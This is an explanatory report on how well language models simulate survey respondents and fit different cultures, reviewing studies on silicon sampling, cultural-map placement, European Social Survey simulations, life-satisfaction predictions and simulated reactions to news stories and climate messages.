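# Language models as stand-ins for people of different cultures, and the risks when the culture is wrong

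## How a model stands in for people, and what it means to fit a culture

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text and then, in most cases, tuned to answer questions and follow instructions. Two uses of these models depend on how well they fit a culture. In the first, a researcher, pollster or company asks the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 45-year-old teacher in Lagos or a retired farmer in Poland, and treats the answers as evidence about real people of that kind. In the second, someone asks the model for advice, such as whether to take a job abroad or marry against their parents' wishes, and the model replies, usually with little information about the norms that person lives by.

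The same error can distort both simulated surveys and personal advice. Suppose a model gives too little weight to family duty. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of the advice three leading models gave on personal dilemmas, suggests this is realistic. On a scale where 3 is neutral, the advice scored about 4.5 for personal autonomy and about 2.8 for orientation towards family. In a country where most adults think a grown child should live near ageing parents, a polling firm that fills its sample with simulated citizens will report a public more relaxed about moving away than the real one is. A daughter there who asks the model about a job abroad will read a lot about her own growth and little about her parents. The firm can check its figure against a proper survey, but the daughter has no such check and may not suspect she needs one.

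### Building a simulated respondent

A simulated respondent usually starts as a row in a survey file. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used the European Social Survey (ESS), which measures attitudes in about thirty countries using random samples. A fixed dictionary turned each participant's codes into English sentences, so that code 2 for gender became "I am female". Each person's sentences formed one paragraph covering twenty variables, including country, age, education, income and political leaning. This paragraph is the profile, and the character it describes is the persona.

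The researcher then adds an instruction to the profile, telling the model either to answer as that person or to predict what such a person would answer. The survey question follows, with its answer scale and an instruction to reply with a single number. Most set-ups leave some randomness in the output, so the same profile may yield a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. The researcher repeats this for every profile and question, averages the numbers by country or age group, and compares the averages with the human ones. A collection of such answers is called a silicon sample. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview.

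The name "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle and colleagues, who published tests of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in 2023. They took thousands of participants in American election surveys, described each in a first-person backstory, and measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete a sentence about that person's vote with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. They argued that the approach could work because a model trained on a whole society's writing contains many biases, and a good profile picks out the one that belongs to the group in question.

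They also had to deal with the fact that internet text does not represent Americans in the right proportions. Their solution was to take the mix of people from the survey and only the link between person and vote from the model:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The sum runs over all backstories. The model supplies the first factor and the survey supplies the second, so the method is only as accurate as the model's predictions of how people with a given background vote.

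The original work tested an American model on American votes, and the results looked excellent. *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) puts the correlations between simulated and real votes above 0.9, but also reports that the backstories included party and ideology, which make a person's vote easy to guess. When a follow-up study left both out, the later GPT-3.5 was accurate slightly over 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the original work. Random guessing in a two-candidate race would be accurate 50% of the time.

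### Four things a simulation can get right

A silicon sample can match a population on group averages, the ranking of groups, the spread of answers within a group, or the answers of individuals. A match on one of these is little evidence of a match on the others.

In a hypothetical country, half the people answer 2 on a ten-point question and half answer 8, so the average is 5. A model simulates a thousand of these citizens and answers 5 every time. Its average is right, but nobody in the country gives that answer, and every individual prediction is off by 3 points. The real answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, while the simulated ones have a standard deviation of 0. This is an extreme case of flattening, the tendency to give members of a group more similar answers than its real members give. The model can also fail to rank countries. If people in a neighbouring country average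 6 and the model answers 5 for them too, the simulation shows no difference between the two countries.

A model can also rank countries correctly while getting their averages wrong. If it puts the two countries at 7 and 8 when the true averages are 5 and 6, the order is right but both averages are 2 points too high. That may be good enough for a firm deciding where to launch a product first, but it won't be for anyone who wants to know whether most people are in favour.

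Suppose next that the model restores the spread by assigning answers at random, so that half the simulated citizens answer 2 and half answer 8. The average and spread now match the real population's, but predictions for individuals are no more accurate. Half the people get their own answer and half get one that is 6 points off, so the average error is still 3. If the researcher scores individual predictions by squared error, as is common, the random version has an average error of 18, while the version that answered 5 for everybody has 9. This scoring method therefore rewards flattening, and a low error is weak evidence that a model can tell one person from another.

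### Measuring the fit

Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers or advice match the values and norms of a named group, according to a stated measure. The definition includes the measure because the measures in use capture different things.

The human data for the comparison often come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run since 1981 in over 120 societies and covers subjects from religion to gender roles. Ten of its questions form the basis of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two dimensions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, and indices of autonomy and post-materialism. Factor analysis condenses the ten into two scores.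 The first runs from traditional to secular values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' scores.

Much of the work on advice uses a different scale, which runs from individualism, where people put personal choice first, to collectivism, where they put family, group and authority first. The two scales overlap because both include respect for authority, but a position on one does not determine the position on the other.

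*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five generations of OpenAI's GPT on the map among 107 countries and territories. Each model answered the ten questions after being told that it was "an average human being" or something equivalent. The paper measured misfit as the distance between a model and a country on the map. GPT-4o, the newest of the five, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, with Libya and Ghana almost as far away. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they were scattered along the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time.

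These models are now old, and their coordinates are less reliable than the decimal places suggest. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found that changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model as far on the map as real countries are from each other. The general direction has held up better. They tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused to answer too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in its self-expression half.

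A distance between two points compares only averages. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used a measure that also reflects how answers are spread. They took 2,556 questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's global surveys, and compared the probability an Anthropic model gave to each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over all questions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the divided country above, a model that always answers 5 matches the average exactly but gets a similarity score of 0, the lowest possible.

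By that stricter measure too, the model came closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. But its answers to individual questions could still differ widely from American opinion. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model almost always gave an answer that is only somewhat more common in America. Naming a country in the prompt could push the model too far the other way. When told to answer as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russians.

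### American and Chinese models

Models tend to resemble populations that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). When nearly all the models tested came from American companies, this tendency could simply have reflected where the developers lived. Researchers could test that explanation once there were strong Chinese models.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten American and ten Chinese models with people from both countries on two questionnaires. One measured moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and the other used 19 WVS items on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or casual sex are ever justifiable. For each model, they computed how closely its pattern of high and low ratings resembled each participant's. Every model they could score was closer to the Americans, though five refused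 to answer some WVS items and were left out of the main comparison on that survey. On the WVS items, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese participants by 0.30 on average, and this gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese-made models. Giving the model a Chinese identity or asking the questions in Chinese helped only slightly.

On the moral questionnaire, the lean was about care, meaning concern about harm to others, which Americans and models rated above everything else and Chinese participants rated as middling. On the WVS items, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment, than Chinese participants were.

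Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, got less uniform results with a different survey. They used one by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism, and added up the differences between each model and each country across all six. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest of all, and both DeepSeek models were further from China than from any other country in the test. But two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, came closest to Iran. The test included only six countries, so a model's closest country may not be a close match, and the results are a reason not to assume that every model leans American on every questionnaire.

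The models' answers came closest to the human scores on individualism. Hofstede's survey measures it with questions such as how much job security matters and whether friends and family respect one's work. A model may answer those questions much as people do and still advise the daughter with the job offer to put herself first.

### Where the lean comes from

The usual explanation is the training text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English, and Durmus and colleagues say that most of their model's training text was also in English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* adds that English-language advice, including self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is heavily individualist. This explanation is plausible but has had little testing. Developers keep their training data secret, and Haslett and colleagues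 concede that they can only speculate.

But Nguyen and Ahmad point out that Alibaba's Qwen models sit as firmly in the self-expression half of the map as the others, even though they were trained heavily on Chinese text. They suspect this is because the test consisted of ten questions asked in English. The language of the test probably doesn't fully explain the result, since the models that Haslett and colleagues questioned in Chinese still resembled Americans more.

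The other possible cause is the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared models before and after this tuning, using questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. Every model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, and more with Americans afterwards. But Durmus and colleagues had earlier varied the amount of training on human preferences and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled.

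Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, offer a way to reconcile the two. Models are normally tuned in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers; in preference tuning, it learns to favour the answers that raters chose over those they rejected. Bhatia and colleagues questioned models at many points during tuning and found that the first stage largely set their values, and did so quickly. One small Llama model, trained on real chatbot conversations, became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance on immigration within the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on synthetic instructions moved towards support for immigration instead. Ordinary preference tuning then changed the models' values little, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. It changed them a good deal more when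 the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in values.

If this carries over from political stances to national differences, a model's values probably depend more on the people or models that wrote the example answers than on the raters. The popular view that American raters give a model American values would then overstate the raters' influence.

Tuning can also enlarge an imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on mixtures of opinions from two groups of Americans, divided by party, education or religion, and varied one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. On the questions the training covered, the models' answers favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. On other questions, the shift went the same way but was weaker. The same mechanism could turn a modest majority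 of American answers in the training examples into a large majority in the model's output, though the experiment did not compare nations.

Liu and colleagues also trained small "student" models on the output of larger "teacher" models, a practice called distillation. The students picked up the teachers' value preferences even when the training material contained no explicit questions of opinion. This gives some support to Haslett and colleagues' guess that the Chinese models may have acquired American values by training on the output of American models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models. The experiment shows that distillation can transfer values, but it doesn't show that this happened with DeepSeek's models.

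### A country is a coarse proxy

Nearly all these tests use country as a proxy for culture, mainly because international surveys group respondents by country. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average hides large differences of opinion within a country, but say they needed some such simplification to compute a score.

In the data of Haslett and colleagues, the average of the Chinese answers to the moral questionnaire resembled individual Americans' answers slightly more than individual Chinese people's. The models' answers leaned towards the Americans' far more strongly than that, so the main finding stands, but "Chinese values" is a poor description of many Chinese people.

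Grouping countries into larger regions also causes problems. The cultural map sorts countries into zones by the values their people express, and *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that this puts the Philippines in the Latin American zone. The paper also assigns people to zones by country of birth, so a woman born in Manila who has lived in Toronto since she was three would count as culturally Latin American.

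All of this also applies to a country label, the words in a prompt that say where a persona or a user comes from. A pollster who wants national averages may be able to tolerate losing the differences between people within a country. But an adviser deals with one person at a time. If half the people in a country answer 2 to a question and half answer 8, advice based on the national average of 5 suits no one.

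## Simulated survey respondents in thirty European countries

The country a person lives in reveals little about that person. Wang tested whether the rest of a simulated respondent's profile makes up for this, using Round 11 of the ESS, which took place in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. The simulated answers depended heavily on the name of the country and hardly at all on the rest of the profile.

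Wang drew 685 participants from each country, as many as the smallest national sample allowed, and had two small open models answer 42 of the survey's questions in each participant's place. The questions covered trust in the police, immigration, religion, health, life satisfaction and other topics. The models were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during a model's training, and models with more of them are usually more capable. Each model answered every question twice, once in the first person as the participant and once in the third person, predicting the participant's answer. That came to 3.5 million attempted answers, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 34.6 million.

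An early version of the profile mistakenly included seven facts that overlapped with the questions, such as how many people the participant could talk to about intimate matters. On that question, the simulated and real answers of individuals correlated at 0.85, but the correlation fell to 0.04 once Wang removed the overlapping facts. The model had been copying the answer from the prompt, so the first figure alone would have made the simulation look much more accurate than it was.

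### Ranking the countries

For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers by country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Qwen did better than Llama, with a median correlation of 0.44 across the 42 questions when given the full profile in the first person.

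Correlations for individual questions varied widely around that median. They were near 0.8 for questions about trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, but negative for 11 questions, meaning the model tended to reverse the order of the countries. Noise in the survey can't explain this, because two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98.

The same answers look much better if all 1,260 averages (30 countries times 42 questions) go into a single calculation, which gives a correlation of 0.82. But some questions use a scale from 0 to 10 and others a scale from 1 to 4, so their averages differ for reasons unrelated to country, and matching those differences raises the correlation. A client who sees only the 0.82 would not know that the model tended to rank countries in reverse order on a quarter of the questions.

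### What the country's name contributes

A simulation could produce differences between countries in two ways. National samples differ in their mix of ages, incomes, education and other traits, so a model that linked these traits to the right attitudes would produce different national averages even if the prompt didn't name the country. The model could also be responding to the country's name.

To separate the two, Wang sorted the profile's 20 variables into ten blocks. One block, made up of gender, age and birth year, served as a base. Wang added each of the other blocks to a nearly empty profile, and also removed each from an otherwise full one, because a block that helps a lot on its own may be redundant once the others are there. Removing the country meant removing the region too, because the survey's region codes begin with a country code.

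With the base alone, the median correlation was −0.03, so the simulated differences between countries bore almost no relation to the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, while the full profile gave only 0.44. No other block had nearly as large an effect. Adding political identity or socioeconomic facts to the base and country made the rankings less accurate, even for questions about income, although the added facts included the participant's income.

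Removing the country name from the full profile worsened the results less than these figures suggest, partly because the other facts contain clues to the country. A simple classifier identified the country from the remaining text 29% of the time, compared with about 3% for always guessing the same country. The experiment without a country name therefore overstates how much can be achieved with the mix of people alone.

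Wang then gave every participant the wrong country and kept the rest of the profile unchanged. If the mix of people were producing the national differences, a false name should have made no difference. On the questions with an ordinary answer scale, the median correlation with the participants' true countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. So the model uses the name, and a false one makes its answers less accurate. But the answers didn't match the falsely named country much better than the true one, so labelling a Bulgarian profile "Sweden" doesn't produce convincingly Swedish answers.

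Wang calls the effect of the name a "country-level assumption", meaning that the model attaches one expectation to each country and revises it little when given details about the person. The expectation could have come from survey results, news coverage or stereotypes, and Wang concedes that the experiments can't tell these apart. The amount of public discussion may offer a clue. People write a great deal about which countries trust their institutions, and the model ranked countries well on that. They write much less about how safe people in different countries feel walking home after dark, and there the model's ranking was backwards.

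### Why some rankings came out backwards

The two worst results concerned homosexuality. The correlation was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and −0.73 on whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt. These negative correlations came mostly from the answer scale rather than from errors about which countries are tolerant.

On both questions, a low number means agreement. ESS participants see a card that spells out the answers, but the models were given only a line such as "Scale: 1-5". If a model treats 5 as the strongest agreement, it will give tolerant countries high numbers and reverse the ranking, even if its assumption about each country is right. Of the 42 questions, 13 had scales that ran against the direction of the question in this way, and these accounted for 10 of the 11 reversed rankings.

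Wang tested the explanation on 22 questions, with and without the country's name, and with and without words for the two ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. When the ends had words, naming the country improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison. Qwen's median correlation on the 22 questions was about 0.32 with bare numbers and 0.65 with words, and Llama showed the same pattern. The size of the wording effect is uncertain because two questions contributed a good part of it, but the effect remained when Wang left them out.

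This should worry anyone who reads tests of cultural bias, because two researchers could ask the same model the same questions, present the scale differently and reach opposite conclusions about which countries its answers portray as tolerant. The problem is also easy to fix, so there is little excuse for a silicon sample that still has it.

### The neighbours' average

A correlation of 0.52 is useful only if no simpler method does as well. Wang's alternative predicts each country's average from the real survey averages of the other countries in its region, without a language model. If the survey had skipped Denmark, for example, a researcher could have estimated the Danish figures from those of the rest of Scandinavia.

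The comparison with the neighbours' average is fair because anyone who checks a silicon sample against a cross-national survey already has the neighbours' results. It is also demanding, because much of what a model could infer from a country's name is general knowledge about the region, such as that people in Nordic countries tend to trust their police. The neighbours' average already reflects these regional patterns, so a model has to add something about the country itself to beat it.

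On ranking, the neighbours' average had a median correlation of 0.55, higher than the model with the full profile. It also beat the prompt containing only the country's name, but by less than the typical difference between two runs of the model under identical conditions.

The neighbours' average was much more accurate than the model on levels, and it came closer on 41 of the 42 questions. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the neighbours' average was typically off by 0.056 and the model by 0.180, or about half a point and almost two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding national income per head to the regional figures improved both results a little further.

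The model's averages were too high overall in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. They also varied too little between countries, with only about 28% of the spread of the real averages. Correcting each question for its own constant shift would remove 54% to 64% of the error, depending on how it is calculated. Even a 64% reduction would leave an error of about 0.064, slightly worse than the neighbours' average, and calculating the shift requires real answers.

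The comparison of rankings is less conclusive, because the model's answer scales had numbers but no words, and it ranked countries backwards on most of the reversed questions. With words at the ends of the scale, a model might well rank countries better than the neighbours' average does. The figure of 0.65 is some evidence for this, but it comes from a different set of questions.

Wang concludes that a silicon sample can support an exploratory ranking of countries if the model has already ranked them accurately on similar questions from a real survey and no survey data from comparable countries exist. A charity could reasonably use such a ranking to start choosing where to run its first survey. It couldn't reasonably use the sample to report that most Bulgarians are satisfied with their health service, because the estimated average may be off by a point or more.

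### The people behind the averages

Within each country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real ones. The median correlation between participants and their simulated counterparts was at most 0.028 in any of the four set-ups, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation between people. For Qwen, it made no detectable difference whether the model answered in the first person as the participant or predicted the participant's answers in the third person. Llama could not be compared in this way because almost a quarter of its third-person answers contained no valid number.

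Attitudes are hard to predict from a profile by any method. Wang fitted a regression to the human answers using age, gender, years of education, income and left–right position, and its median correlation was only 0.21. Unlike the models, the regression had the advantage of learning from the survey. Still, it shows that the profiles contained some usable information and that the models used almost none of it.

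The simulated people's answers had a spread roughly 60% as wide as real people's. But when Wang ran the same profiles again, 95% of the variation within countries turned out to come from randomness in the model's output. Two simulated Poles who gave different answers might have swapped them on another run. Labeling the ends of the scale with words raised the median correlation for individuals on the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079, which is still very low.

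How well a model matches a country's average answers does not predict how well it matches individuals there. Qwen's averages matched Switzerland's pattern of answers much better than Israel's (0.91 against 0.75), but it matched individuals better in Israel (0.077 against 0.014). In 232 of the 435 possible pairs of countries, the country with the better match on averages had the worse match for individuals.

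A simulation has some reason to rely on a respondent's country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the same round of the ESS to measure how closely 50,116 participants' answers resembled those of ten commercial models, which answered without a persona. For most of the models, country alone explained 15% to 22% of the differences in closeness between people, at least as much as 15 personal characteristics combined. Adjusting the data to give every country the same mix of people barely reduced the gaps between countries. But country and personal characteristics together explained 28% to 43%, well above either alone. The study measured closeness to a model rather than answers to individual questions, but the result suggests that a simulation that responds only to country misses a good deal.

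A researcher could also tell the model more about each person. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a survey taken in Taiwan after the elections of January 2024. Each prompt contained five demographic facts about a person, their real answers to 28 questions, and the share of the population choosing each option on 14 other questions. The model then predicted the person's answers to those 14 questions.

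The best of three language models got 52.1% of the answers exactly right. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 46.6%. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, scored 58.3% after training on the answers of about 960 other participants. Ku and colleagues emphasise that the language model came within about 6 points of the random forest without any such training. This framing is generous, because the model improved on always guessing the most common answer by 5.5 points, while the random forest improved on it by 11.7.

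Accuracy varied greatly by subject. The models averaged 67% on which party would do most for welfare, a question where knowing someone's party loyalty helps a lot. They averaged only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, the central divide in its politics, while the random forest reached 56%. That question's 11-point scale makes exact matches harder, but the random forest's predictions used the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspected that safety training might make the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. When they tested versions without that training, one model did worse on the question and another did better, which left the explanation unconfirmed.

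### Larger models

Wang's models are small by current standards, which Wang lists as a limitation. Other tests suggest that this limitation matters. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, found that scores rose steadily with size in the four model families it could compare. It also found that instruction tuning helped models above about 10 billion parameters but seemed to hurt smaller ones. Both of Wang's models are instruction-tuned and below that size.

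In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) compared 85 models that shared a design and a body of training text to isolate the effect of computing power. On World Values Survey questions, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the prediction error by a roughly constant proportion. Tests on 35 other open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, suggested that predictions would keep improving, but more slowly and less reliably for populations poorly represented in English-language web text.

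The Taiwanese study can't show whether size matters, because it tested three unrelated models. One with 27 billion parameters slightly outscored one with 120 billion, but the two came from different developers, and Ku and colleagues think the smaller one was trained on more Chinese text.

The most direct answer comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, who tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, including the ESS. They asked how many randomly chosen real people it would take to estimate a population's answers as accurately as the model does:

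r = V / G

Here V is the average variance of a single person's answer, and G is the model's average squared error. A model with a smaller error is equivalent to a larger sample of respondents. Where opinion splits 60 to 40, a sample of 100 people is typically off by about 5 percentage points, a sample of 23 by about 10, and a sample of 7 by more than 18.

The five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, were worth 6 to 8 respondents, and GPT-6-astra was worth 21. Size and quality clearly help, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, did no better on average than a poll of 23 people. Some of the older results may also have been in the training data, since Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on one long-running American survey. On polls taken after the models' training, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, the range was 7 to 49 respondents.

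Bang and colleagues included a baseline much like Wang's, using another population's real answer to the same question. It was worth 10 respondents, more than any open model but less than the best commercial ones. It is still unclear whether those commercial models can also beat an average of several neighbours' answers, which should be a stronger baseline. Checking one model against another won't settle whether a particular estimate is accurate, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than 5 percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

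### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Wang's finding that models understate differences between countries also holds for larger models and outside Europe. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, predict the life satisfaction of 1,000 WVS participants from each of 64 countries. The participants' profiles were more detailed than Wang's, covering health, trust, religion and how free people felt. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regressions trained on part of the same survey. The prompts used a scale from 0 to 10, while the WVS question uses 1 to 10, which may have added slightly to the models' errors.

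After adjusting for personal circumstances, countries' actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models placed nearly all countries within half a point of the United States, even though every profile named the country. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models predicted little or none of this difference. They also missed most of the shortfall in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

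Part of the trouble seems to be that the models rely on how close phrases are in meaning. Pataranutaporn and colleagues invented pairs of experiences, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, and gave the models made-up findings that one raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They then asked about phrases that lay between the two in meaning. In three of the four models, predicted life satisfaction changed gradually from one end to the other, and the direction reversed when the researchers swapped the findings. This could explain why the models gave education far more weight than it has in the survey, since people often praise education as a route to a good life.

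When the researchers added to Claude 3.5 Haiku's prompt that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is usually lower than elsewhere, its errors for those countries shrank but did not disappear. Its predictions also changed for Latin America and other places that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

Newer models still understate the differences between people. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six of them and 93,901 people. Among people at the same income level, the spread of predicted life satisfaction was 24% to 60% narrower than the real spread. Regressions and the random forest in Taiwan also narrowed the spread, so the narrowing is partly a result of making one best guess per person. The models did reproduce the tendency of poorer people to differ more from one another in life satisfaction than richer people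 do. When Powdthavee changed only the stated income in a profile, Claude Sonnet 5's prediction changed with it. Current models evidently respond to more than the country's name, at least when the profile is detailed and the subject is well studied.

Language models can also predict about as well as regression on suitable tasks. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, gave four models facts about 125 countries and had them predict how willing people there believe others are to pay for climate action. The predictions were off by about 5 percentage points and correlated with the survey results at 0.77, which was about as good as regression. The models were estimating one national figure from others and did not have to play a person.

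Even there, accuracy fell in poorer countries with less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the same for life satisfaction, and in the tests by Bang and colleagues the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on the African, Latin American and global collections. This limits the one use that Wang leaves open. A simulated ranking is most useful where no comparable country has been surveyed. That is rare in Europe and more common in poorer regions, where the models are least accurate.

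## Simulated reactions to news stories, officials and other people

A campaign can use a silicon sample of opinions to find out where the public stands, but it usually wants to know how people will react to something, such as a news story, a new form or an opponent's offer. To measure the effect of a story, researchers take the difference between the average answers of people who read it and people who didn't. A simulation can get this difference exactly right even if it puts everyone 2 points too high. But if the real difference is a tenth of a point, the simulation can be useless even when every average is right to within half a point.

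### A populist news story in 15 countries

Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, ran an early test of this by repeating an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The original experiment, published by Bos and colleagues in 2020, had 7,286 participants from 14 European countries and Israel. Participants first rated their relative deprivation, meaning how vulnerable they felt politically, socially and economically, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then read one of four versions of a news story that forecast economic trouble, with a quarter of participants reading each. One version was factual, and the others blamed political elites, immigrants or both. Finally, participants rated their agreement with statements about how far the story had persuaded them and how ready they were to act on it, again from 1 to 7.

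For the simulation, Kwok and colleagues put each participant's profile, deprivation ratings and version of the story into a half-completed questionnaire, and GPT-3.5 filled in the next rating. They fitted the same regression to the human and simulated answers and checked whether each effect had the same sign in both. On their measure, sign agreement, guessing would score about 50%, and an effect very close to zero can't score 100% because the measure allows for the uncertainty in both estimates.

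The effects on persuasion, in points on the seven-point scale, were as follows:

| | Humans | GPT-3.5 | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming elites | +0.068 | +0.570 | 99% |
| Blaming immigrants | −0.111 | −0.749 | 100% |
| Each extra point of deprivation | +0.277 | +0.004 | 79% |
| Extra effect of blaming both | −0.120 | +1.111 | 1.6% |

In the first three rows, the simulated effects have the same signs as the human ones. This includes a result that surprised Bos and colleagues, who had expected blaming immigrants to make the story more persuasive. But the sizes are badly wrong. The simulated effect of blaming elites was about eight times the human one, and deprivation had almost no effect in the simulation. Between a person who rates their deprivation at 2 and one who rates it at 6, the human figures imply a gap of 1.1 points in persuasion, while the simulated figures imply a gap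 of 0.016. For the two kinds of blame, a guess of "no effect" would have been much closer to the human results than GPT-3.5 was.

A campaign that relied on this simulation would have concluded that the wording of the story matters a great deal and the audience hardly at all. Among the real participants, one point of deprivation made about four times as much difference as blaming elites. A ministry worried about populist news would have made the same mistake, and would have watched the articles when it should have paid more attention to who felt left behind. (Nobody assigned deprivation at random, so the human figures don't show that relieving it would make people harder to persuade.)

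The +0.570 for blaming elites is an average over stories that also blamed immigrants and stories that didn't. With groups of equal size, this average and the last row of the table imply that blaming elites alone raised the simulated score by only about 0.01, compared with 0.13 in humans. Adding elites to a story that already blamed immigrants raised the simulated score by about 1.13, compared with 0.01 in humans. A campaign relying on the simulation would therefore have expected a large gain from blaming elites in an anti-immigrant story, although doing so had almost no effect on people.

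Naming the participant's country helped only with the differences between countries in average scores. Sign agreement on those differences rose from 51% to 70% when the country was named, which fits Wang's later results on survey answers. For the effects of blame and deprivation, it rose only from 62% to 64%. The regression also assumed that each version of the story had the same effect everywhere, so the test can't show whether GPT-3.5 could reproduce differences in how Greeks and Swedes react to the same story. The simulated national differences were also much too small. Greeks scored 1.11 points above the average on persuasion and Swedes 0.78 below it, while their simulated counterparts scored 0.22 above and 0.04 below.

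Prompting in participants' native languages removed the benefit of naming the country. When all the prompts were in the same language, whichever of the 12 it was, GPT-3.5 still got the direction of national differences right more often than chance. When each country's prompts were in its own language, it no longer did so reliably. Assigning languages to countries at random did about as badly. This is probably because each language shifts GPT-3.5's answers differently, so using one language for everyone from a country adds that shift to the country's average. Native speakers had checked the translations, so bad translation probably isn't the cause. The language of a question can also change a model's advice.

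### Climate messages and newer models

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and 15 countries is a small sample. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and effort in a task that paid for up to eight trees, with each outcome converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

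The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions trained on the human data, with errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10. A pollster who checks a simulation against survey answers from Chile or Morocco therefore learns very little about whether it will predict reactions there.

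Making the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added real answers from six similar participants to each prompt, the errors for individuals shrank, but the errors in the effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error on tree planting rose from 8 points to 44. Part of the problem is that the models tied action too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. Telling the model to loosen this link didn't reliably help.

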